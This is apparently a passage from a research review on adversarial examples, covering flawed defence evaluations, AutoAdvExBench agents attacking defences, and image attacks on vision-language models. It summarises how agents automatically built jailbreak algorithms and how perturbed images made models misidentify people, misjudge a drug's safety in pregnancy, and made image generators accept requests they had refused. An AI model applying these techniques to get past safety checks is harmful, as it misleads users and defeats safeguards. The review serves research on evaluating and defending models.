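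### From 61.8% to 11.3%

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack from familiar parts:

1. Make a copy of the model without CrossMax and compute the gradients on that, so that they no longer depend on a few selected layers.
2. Average the gradients over several draws of the random noise and shifts, as EOT does.
3. Run the attack for more steps.
4. Test the resulting pictures on the full defence, with CrossMax in place.

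On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from the claimed 61.8% to 11.3%, and on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% to 13.8%. The evaluation used 100 images, so each final figure is uncertain by six or seven points either way, which is much too little to account for the drops.

These are the revised figures, from 2025. The first version of the study, posted in November 2024, reported a robust accuracy near zero. Its attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its change to 8/255 but measured that change from the picture the previous round had produced, when it should have measured from the original. A colour value that began at 100 could reach 108 after the first round, 116 after the second, and the maximum of 255 by the last.

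Fort found the error in December 2024, after his own version of the attack, which kept track of the total change, gave inconsistent results. Fort (2025) recounts in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that he then examined the team's code and measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. The changes could in theory reach 160/255, and one published example shows a clearly visible change of 83/255. Zhang confirmed the error in an email on 10 December, and Tramèr, the study's senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later.

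This bug made a defence look weaker than it was, which is unusual for errors in this field. Comparing each final image with its original would have caught it.

Fort also objected that the team had tested a simple demonstration version from a public notebook. He attacked a stronger model that used all 54 layers of ResNet152, within the proper budget, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This result is compatible with 13.8% for the weaker version and is less than half of the 46.29% or more that he and Lakshminarayanan had reported for models of this kind.

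His other objection is that some successful attacks within the benchmark's budget also seemed to change what people saw. He showed a lecture audience attacked pictures of a house and the sea, with a short list of classes to choose from, and most people agreed with the model that they showed a road and a mountain. Two pictures and a restricted choice are weak evidence, though Bartoldson and colleagues had found the same effect in about a tenth of attacked pictures. If the share were similar here, it would explain only a small part of the fall to 13.8%.

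Even after the correction, the defence measures as more robust than an ordinary network. As with ME-Net, training on degraded pictures may have made the network's features slightly more robust, or a stronger attack might remove the remaining robustness.

### Recognisable attacks on ordinary networks

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments suggest that the recognisable pictures could also come from the way the attack is built. They attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, without their defences. A normal attack towards a description of Cambridge University produced noise. Adding random noise during the attack gave a hint of structure, and adding small random shifts made the shapes of buildings visible. When they also built the change as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, they got a clear picture. The same method produced recognisable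 objects when used on ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

The defence builds the same noise, shifts and multiple resolutions into the model. Any gradient for the original picture passes back through all four copies, so it is a sum of patterns at four resolutions. Attacks are therefore likely to be recognisable whether or not the network that receives the copies is robust. An adversarially trained network, by contrast, takes an ordinary picture as input, so the alignment has to come from what the network has learned.

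A gradient describes only one direction, even when it reflects real features. It may show that a network has learned what an apple looks like, and that drawing one raises the score for "apple". But the same network can also respond to a meaningless pattern, and it is robust only if no change within the budget gives a wrong class the highest score. The stronger attack found changes that did this for most pictures.

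## SABRE and the automation of attacks, 2024–2026

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a defence called SABRE (Diallo and Patras, 2024). It filters an image's spectrum (its mix of coarse and fine patterns) and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Carlini found a bug in the evaluation code and cut SABRE's robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line. The code then went through three revisions, and by July 2024 he had broken each one with another one-line change.

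### Four versions and four lines of code

The original code attacked SABRE through a BPDA wrapper, which weakened the attack by replacing a usable gradient with a substitute. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini removed the wrapper, so the attack followed the real defence's gradient. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and to 0% with 100 attack iterations. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also 0%.

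Diallo and Patras responded by modifying the defence and adding a component that their published paper had not described. The new code rounded values, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. Carlini then added a BPDA wrapper around the rounding step, and the attack succeeded on every image against a CIFAR-10 model he had trained.

The attack succeeded only 21% of the time on MNIST, but this is weak evidence for SABRE. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 (binarisation) erases most small changes. With a budget of 0.3, for example, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0. The attack succeeded 13% of the time against binarisation alone, so the rest of SABRE seems to have made the model easier to fool.

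The third version appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini commented out the rounding line while the attack ran, which restored a usable gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. The fourth appeared to have 100% because the attack was lowering the loss instead of raising it, which made the images easier to classify. Putting a minus sign in front of the step size reduced accuracy to 4%, which is worse than random guessing.

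All four changes corrected how the attack searched, and none depended on a new fact about neural networks. An ordinary classifier's accuracy also drops to about 0% under PGD, so the final figures show only that the attack could remove any protection added by filtering and reconstruction as implemented here. They do not explain why the underlying classifier was vulnerable. The case is much more informative about evaluation, since the peer reviewers had accepted results containing several impossible or implausible numbers.

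### Impossible results as warning signs

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating defences against adversarial attacks in 2019. Some of its checks require only the numbers reported in a paper, and SABRE's published results failed at least three of them.

Worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an input unchanged. Yet SABRE's speech-recognition model had an accuracy of 83.57% without an attack and between 91% and 95% with one. A one-point difference might be chance in a defence that makes random choices, but a rise of at least seven points suggests that the attack was helping the model. An attack that steps in the wrong direction would have this effect.

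Accuracy should also fall to the level of guessing when the attacker's budget is large enough. SABRE's reported accuracy was 92.66% at a budget of ε = 0.5. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so this budget lets an attacker move every value to 0.5 and turn every test picture into the same solid grey image. A classifier gives that image one label, which is correct for at most one class. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%. A defence that makes random choices might label the grey image differently each time, but its average accuracy would still be 10%.

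If SABRE's figure came from ten such classes, then for more than 80% of the images the attack missed an adversarial example that anyone could have written down in advance. That is a good reason to distrust the attack's results at smaller budgets, although it does not directly measure the model's robustness there. In practice, accuracy should fall sharply well before the budget reaches 0.5. Carlini and colleagues note that noise with an ℓ∞ size of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

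The last sign was that PGD did less damage than FGSM. A single full-sized PGD step from the original image is the same as FGSM, so an iterative attack with sensible settings should do at least as well. When it does worse, the gradients may be masked or the steps too large. Plotting the loss after each step helps find the fault, because a working attack should mostly move the loss in the intended direction.

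Other items on the checklist require new experiments:

- Double the number of iterations. If the attack succeeds more often, the original run was too short.
- Attack an undefended model that contains the same awkward components, such as rounding. If this fails too, the components are blocking the attack.
- Try any new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken.
- For a randomised defence, fix the random choices and check that the attack then works.
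- Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

The last rule can matter a great deal. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they fool the model on every image.

Testing the attack on an ordinary network would probably have exposed the reversed sign at once. Still, Carlini and colleagues expect that some useless defences would pass every item on the checklist, and they point out that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not.

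These checks are also mechanical enough for software to apply. Carlini used GPT-4 with the checklist to look for flaws in the SABRE paper. A benchmark published the following year tested whether language models could also write working attacks, which is much harder than finding a suspicious number.

### From 612,495 papers to 51 implementations

One practical reason to automate the work is that few papers re-evaluate existing defences. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was only one such paper for every ten that proposed new defences. Another reason is that much of a re-evaluation is plain programming. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 conference defences they studied as they did attacking them.

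Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected published image defences and asked language models to break them. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues describe how they chose the defences:

1. They collected 612,495 papers from ten years of a public preprint archive. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples.
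2. GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence.
3. The team discarded papers without a link to public code, then read through the rest and kept 211 that were definitely defences and differed enough from one another.
4. They tried to run the code. After a few hours of work on each, most of it still did not run, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions.

That left 46 papers, or about a fifth of the 211. They yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and other researchers had reimplemented some of them. The team does not treat a failure to run as evidence against a defence. But a defence that nobody can run is hard to test, so the published record of broken defences leaves out many that were never properly examined.

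For comparison, the team added 24 teaching versions of defences from a Google self-study course. These also come from the literature, but their programmers rewrote them to be as short and clear as possible.

A model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within the usual budget, or within 0.3 on MNIST. The limit applies to the total change from the original image. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere had exceeded that limit by mistake. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the returned images is less than half its clean accuracy. The team warns that the results are not a definitive verdict on any one defence, because some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

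### Why real code was harder to break

The models worked as agents that could write files, run programs and revise their attacks after seeing the results. The figures below for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the first version of the study, and the others come from the final version.

| Attacker | Real implementations broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
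| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Most of the gap seems to come from the programming. Carlini, Rando and colleagues divided each attack into four stages, and recorded how many of the 51 real implementations Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one:

1. Turn the defence into a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities (31 implementations).
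2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has a gradient (22).
3. Run FGSM and check that the gradient points in a useful direction (13).
4. Extend it to an iterative attack such as PGD (11).

Half of the 40 failures therefore came at the first stage, before the agent had attacked anything. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version lacks.

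Gradient masking accounts for many of the later failures. In one case the agent could not differentiate a component, so it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which was not zero but had no connection with the defence. Fixing a gradient that exists but points in the wrong direction is the part of the job that most resembles research, and the agents never managed it.

In early tests, giving the model the paper describing the defence did not improve its attacks, and including a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference.

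Some of the real defences also withstood the attacks because they work. TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019, had 85.4% clean accuracy in this test, and the best agent reduced it to 57.2%. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 53.08%, which is more than half its clean accuracy, so even a much better attacker would probably not have broken it by the benchmark's rule. Several other adversarially trained models kept around 60% to 67% accuracy under attack. A perfect score on the real implementations is therefore probably unattainable, and 37% somewhat understates the agents' success on the defences that could be broken.

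Other defences survived because they were too hard for the agents to break. Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept 83.7% accuracy against the only agent that produced a valid attack, although human researchers had already largely broken a version of this defence. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence from 85.0% to 2.0%, close to what the human experts had achieved in 2020.

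The collection also included SABRE. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the original version's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% and the third version's from 87.9% to 18.6%, but no agent broke the second. The second version's clean accuracy of 99.4% suggests that the benchmark tested it on MNIST. Carlini's own attack had succeeded only 21% of the time there, which is too low to count as a break in this benchmark.

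An agent's failure to break a defence is poor evidence that the defence is robust, because the agent may have been unable to run the code. A successful attack shows that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, but researchers already expect this of almost any network without adversarial training. The benchmark's score does not show whether the defence moved those examples further from the original inputs.

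### Agents that improve attack algorithms

The public table of attack runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest one named in the final study's summary is Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Coding agents have improved much since then, so 37% is probably well below what the models of late 2026 could achieve. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since an attempt on one defence in the first version of the study cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees.

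The closest 2026 result concerns attacks on language models. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave coding agents a library of existing attack programs, the programs' past results and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, tested it and added it to the library, with no human involved. The attacks were white-box and designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse or follow instructions planted by an attacker.

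The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. Against one safety model, the best succeeded on up to 40% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with at most 10% for earlier methods. A later version of *Claudini* (2026) reports 80%, compared with 50%. *Claudini* argues that a defence should at minimum withstand this kind of automated research.

That seems a reasonable demand for image defences as well, although the agents in this study had a considerable advantage over those in AutoAdvExBench. They started with working attack code and a working test, so they skipped the stage at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed most often. They also did significantly worse without the library of earlier methods. This may not be a serious limitation for testing defences, because Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing techniques to circumvent all thirteen defences they chose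 in 2020.

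## Image attacks on vision-language models, 2025–2026

Most of the models in the earlier rounds only chose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer open questions about pictures, and their developers train them on far more data. The evidence from 2026 suggests that scale has not removed a weakness that researchers found in much smaller networks in 2013. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled six production models with PGD and a transfer method from 2016.

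### How a picture reaches the language model

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. An image encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, a projector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model generates the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so it cannot check the encoder's output against them.

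Many of these models use an encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP has one encoder, f, for pictures and another, g, for text, and its training brings a picture's vector close to the vector of its caption. To classify a picture x, a program encodes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks

ĉ = the class c with the highest cos(f(x), g(t_c)),

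where t_c is the description of class c. An attacker can therefore aim at a meaning instead of a label, by changing the picture slightly until its vector lies close to that of another picture or phrase. If a second model's encoder arranges pictures in a similar way, the same change may fool that model too.

Two results suggest that an attack's success depends much more on the image encoder than on the language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined one language model with several image encoders. Attacks transferred well between CLIP-based encoders but poorly between different families of encoders. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 82.1% of images against the 7-billion-parameter version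 of the open model Qwen2.5-VL and 82.3% against the 72-billion-parameter version.

### Wrong answers from production models

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.2, along with several image generators. They made their adversarial examples using public CLIP models, without access to the target systems' weights, and usually limited perturbations to 8/255. The table gives their main results.

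| Goal of the attack | Attacked pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model call a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8 | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (a Gemini 3 image model) |
| Make a model name a different, chosen public figure | 90 | 22.2% to 54.4% |
| Stop a model from recognising a public figure | The same 90 | 84.4% to 95.6% |
| Make an image generator accept an explicit picture | 100 | 82% to 94% |
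| Make an image generator edit a picture of a protected public figure | 100 | 86% |

The two rows on naming people cover four models because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone in that test. In the last two rows, the image generators had refused every unaltered picture.

Zhang and colleagues worry mainly about the trust people place in these systems. Someone who asks Grok to check a photograph on X, or asks ChatGPT to compare two products, assumes the model is working from the picture on the screen. An attacker can exploit that trust to spread a conspiracy theory, link an innocent person to a crime or sell an inferior watch. In one test, the attack made an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects look to the models like a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models responded in every trial that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy.

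Safety training does not help much here because the model is giving a reasonable answer about the wrong picture, not breaking a rule. In a related problem, the image generators accepted requests they should have refused, but the pictures they produced usually still showed the original subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety check relies on the altered encoding while the generator works from the visible content.

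The success rates depend heavily on the test. The researchers chose the pictures by hand and tested only eight historical photographs. At a budget of 4/255, attempts to make a model name a chosen person almost never worked. Text in a picture also makes the attack harder. Changing only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed against every model, and the drug pictures needed a budget of 32/255. An attentive person can see some of the changes at high resolution. However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used an old method, and a real attacker could try many versions in private before posting one.

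They also infer that the attacks transfer because they work on concepts that models share, not on the quirks of one model. When they ran the attack on random noise with the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking" as the target, the result contained a figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words. Their explanation is plausible, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan got recognisable shapes out of CLIP partly by adding noise and shifts during the attack, so the method may account for some of the recognisable content. The transfer to unknown commercial systems is stronger evidence that the models have something in common.

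### Stronger attacks and newer models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer commercial models on 1,000 pairs of pictures each. They altered one picture in each pair to try to make the model describe it as if it were the other, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the descriptions matched. They could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range, twice the usual limit in the Zhang study.

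| Model | Best of two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The older attacks would have made the GPT-5.6 models look much more robust than they are. Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The new attack succeeded on 69.6% of pictures with GPT-5.5, more than with any GPT-5.6 model, but its 77.6% success rate on Gemini 3.5 Flash was slightly lower than on that model's successor.

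Simple image processing gave limited protection. Across six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best of six such defences lowered it to 58.7%.

### Defences for the CLIP encoder

If the encoder is the weak point, the obvious remedy is to make it more robust. Ordinary CLIP has almost no robustness. One version classifies 63.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and PGD reduces this to 0.0% with a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget.

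Adversarial training helps, as it does for smaller classifiers. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 38.39% at 1/255 across several datasets, with a clean accuracy of 55.84%. The choice of training data matters because people use CLIP on many kinds of pictures. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) finds that two methods of brief adversarial training on ImageNet lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by about 45 to 50 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. Training adversarially from the start on more varied data largely avoided such losses.

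Because adversarial training takes a lot of compute, many researchers instead try to correct attacked images when the model receives them. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that representative earlier defences of several kinds, including adversarially trained ones, lose accuracy sharply as the attacker's budget grows. *ATAC* (2025) tests its correction method against two adaptive attacks designed specifically to defeat it.

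Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, use a backdoor to detect attacks. A backdoor is normally a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model so that a certain trigger produces a chosen response. Here the defender plants it, and the trigger is the trace that an attack leaves inside the encoder:

1. Attack 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measure the average shift this causes in the internal values of one layer.
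2. Keep the part of the shift that lies in directions ordinary pictures hardly use, and call it t.
3. Choose an output direction y that ordinary pictures also hardly use, and add ΔW = y·tᵀ/‖t‖² to the layer's weights. Since ΔW·t = y, a picture shifted along t now produces a response along y.
4. Flag any picture whose response exceeds a fixed threshold.
5. Repair flagged pictures with a small change of up to 4/255. Two gradient steps push the encoding away from where the attack left it, and a third pulls it towards the region where ordinary pictures lie.

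On ImageNet, this raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 0.0% to 39.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 63.9% to 60.3%. When Wang and colleagues made the attacker also keep the response below the threshold, robust accuracy fell to 27.2%.

Even 27.2% is probably too high. The adaptive attack tried to fool the edited classifier and its detector but did not account for the repair. Removing the repair's two steps away from the attacked encoding lowers average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 52.3% to 22.3%, so the repair provides most of the robustness. Wesego and Rooshenas found a similar omission in the evaluation of CLIPure, and correcting it removed all of that defence's robustness. The attack on the backdoor defence also ran for only ten steps.

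Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the defence averaged 35.3% accuracy on general object datasets but only 8.2% on scenes. It did little to protect LLaVA, a complete, open vision-language model. With LLaVA's caption score on unaltered pictures set to 100, two transfer attacks cut the score to 21.1 and 19.1, and the defence raised these to 24.6 and 23.6.

Researchers found the same pattern in 2025 in twelve defences for language models, most of which failed once attackers adapted to them.

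### Purifiers in front of a shopping agent

An agent that acts on images can do more damage than a model that only describes them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diffusion purifiers, which clean an image before another model reads it, could protect a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to pick the right product from five on a web page. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product so that the agent would choose it. The perturbation budget was 64/255, large enough for people to see the changes, but human annotators could still recognise the products.

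Without a defence, the attacks steered the agent to the attacker's chosen product on 43 of 60 pages. The table shows how often the agent picked the right product with each defence.

| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Four-step diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
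| Random noise only | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |

Purification clearly did better than compression or noise here, even against an attacker who knew about it, but the figures in the last column are only upper limits. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for three times as long on 20 pages, accuracy with the fixed-noise purifier fell from 95% to 80%, so the original attack had stopped too early. The four-step purifier lost only 2.5 points in the same check. Lin and colleagues did not report this check for the version with 80.8%, so that promising figure is harder to judge.

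Web pages also showed that shrinking an image before purifying it can reduce accuracy, a problem that is usually harder to see with photographs of single objects. Existing purifiers often shrink their input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model expects. On questions about text in photographs, this lowered the vision-language model's clean accuracy by 35.7 points, while cleaning the picture in overlapping tiles at its full size lowered it by only 4.0 points. Attacks also work best on the small details that shrinking destroys. An attack at 8/255 that changed only the letters succeeded on 64% of pictures, compared with 5% when it changed an equal area elsewhere.

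### What scale has changed

Larger models cope better with many image changes that nobody has optimised to fool them. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models on colour shifts, masks, corruptions and artistic versions of objects. The average error rate these changes caused was 13.4 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size, and 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data. Larger models are usually trained on more data, and when the researchers separated the two effects, data accounted for only about half a point. They did not test gradient-based attacks.

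Making a model larger seems to help much less against an attacker who searches for the most damaging change to an image. Wang and colleagues compared two undefended CLIP models, one with almost three times as many weights as the other. On tasks such as telling pet breeds apart, the larger model had higher clean accuracy (84.2%, compared with 71.8%), but robust accuracy at 1/255 was 0.3% for both. Bartoldson and colleagues found, however, that larger networks benefit more from adversarial training.

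The consequences of image attacks have changed more than the attacks themselves. A wrong label from a test classifier harmed nobody, but a vision-language model may give medical advice, choose a product or decide whether a platform accepts a picture. One altered picture can also affect several systems. Zhang and colleagues found that Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk when given an attacked photograph of Donald Trump, so an agent that looks a picture up online may get the same wrong identification again.

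They expect the models to remain vulnerable in the near future and recommend changes to the systems around them. One is to have models explain their answers, since Grok sometimes revealed the attack by naming the product the attacker had imitated. Another is to have cameras sign photographs cryptographically. A signature could reveal alterations to a photograph regardless of the model's encoder, but it would protect only platforms that check for one.

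## The non-robust features experiment and its critics

Attacks developed on a public model also work on commercial vision-language models, so separately trained networks must respond to some of the same small changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed this to faint patterns in photographs that predict the correct label on ordinary pictures but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards anything that predicts the label. To test this, they trained a network on pictures that all appeared to have the wrong label. It still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

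### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

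It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature, in their sense, meets the condition for usefulness but not the one for robustness. Suppose furriness averages 0.6 in the first formula and a faint texture averages 0.4. If an attacker can lower furriness by 0.2 and the texture by 0.7, furriness still averages 0.4 and remains useful, but the texture averages −0.3 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training favours furriness only because it predicts the label slightly better.

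### Training on wrong labels

The relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and choose a wrong class, such as "deer".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the network answer "deer", with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Save the changed picture with the label "deer".
5. After doing this for the whole training set, train a new network on the saved pictures and test it on unmodified images with their true labels.

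To a person, the saved pictures look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong class at random for each picture. In the other, they used a fixed rule that labelled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran both versions with a perturbation budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine broad classes.

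| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test because a network that learned from the visible animals would call every test cat a "deer" and score close to 0%. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the label from the fixed rule only 16.2%. It had learned to recognise deer from the changes made to pictures of cats, which would be impossible if those changes exploited only a quirk of the original network.

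Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment using an adversarially trained network, which should depend much less on non-robust features, in step 1. The new network trained on the resulting images gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images and the label from the fixed rule for 65.5%. It learned from the visible animals because the images had no strong hidden pattern to learn from.

### Stripping a data set to robust features

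If non-robust features cause the weakness, removing them from the training data should make an ordinary network more robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep:

1. Take a training picture x and record the values g(x) in the network's last hidden layer.
2. Start from another training picture, chosen at random, and change it by gradient descent to minimise ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖, with no limit on the size of the change.
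3. Save the result x′ with the label of x.
4. Train a new network on the saved pictures in the ordinary way.

The starting picture is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it should not help predict the label. The control was a "non-robust" data set built in the same way from an ordinary network. The table gives results on the original CIFAR-10 test images under ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
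|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust data | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust data | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data therefore gave an ordinary network some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered the network's accuracy by at most two points. Part of the shortfall came from the unusual look of the new images. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 62.49% on test images processed in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary ones.

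### The features account of transfer

Adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on different data, as expected if non-robust features are a property of the photographs. Two networks trained on separate halves of a data set will learn many of the same faint patterns, so reversing a pattern can make both misclassify an image.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50 network, and separately measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The designs that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also fooled more often. Five designs is a small sample, but there would be no reason to expect this pattern if adversarial examples came from accidental flaws in each network.

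### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues had used a simple mathematical model the year before to argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

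With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which lowers the accuracy of their average to 0.13%. The reliable feature stays close to +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

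No classifier can avoid the conflict in this model. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The reliable feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, and the classifier can mislabel at most a fifth of those, because it errs on only 1% of all inputs. The attack makes the other 95% look exactly like inputs from the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier labels these attacked inputs correctly only where it would have mislabelled the ordinary inputs they resemble. That happens for at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

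More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution. The model also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between classifiers, since every accurate classifier relies on the same weak features. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) generalises part of the argument and finds that, for loss functions that are linear in the features, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from the non-robust features.

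### Whether image classes are far enough apart

The two classes overlap in this model, because the same input could come from either. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured whether real image classes also overlap. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the minimum was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy pictures.

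Yang and colleagues then proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It assigns a picture to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. An attacked picture is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label cannot change. They concluded that current methods cause the loss of accuracy seen in adversarial training. Robust networks did much worse on test images than on training images, and dropout narrowed the gap for two of the training methods.

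The proof assumes a classifier built with knowledge of every possible picture in each class, which no training set provides. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a perfect robust classifier can exist without being learnable from data. In its example, one coordinate reveals the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. The robust classifier instead uses an arbitrary rule over all the other coordinates, and training examples do not show how that rule treats combinations missing from the training set.

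The measured distances may also be misleading, because they are distances between pictures in a data set, and a possible picture of another class could be much closer. Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of 8/255 could in effect turn a picture into one of another class, although the nearest picture of another class in the CIFAR-10 training set is about 54/255 away. Yang and colleagues therefore showed that the toy model's conflict need not apply to photographs, but not that photographs are free of it.

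Non-robust features do not always force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

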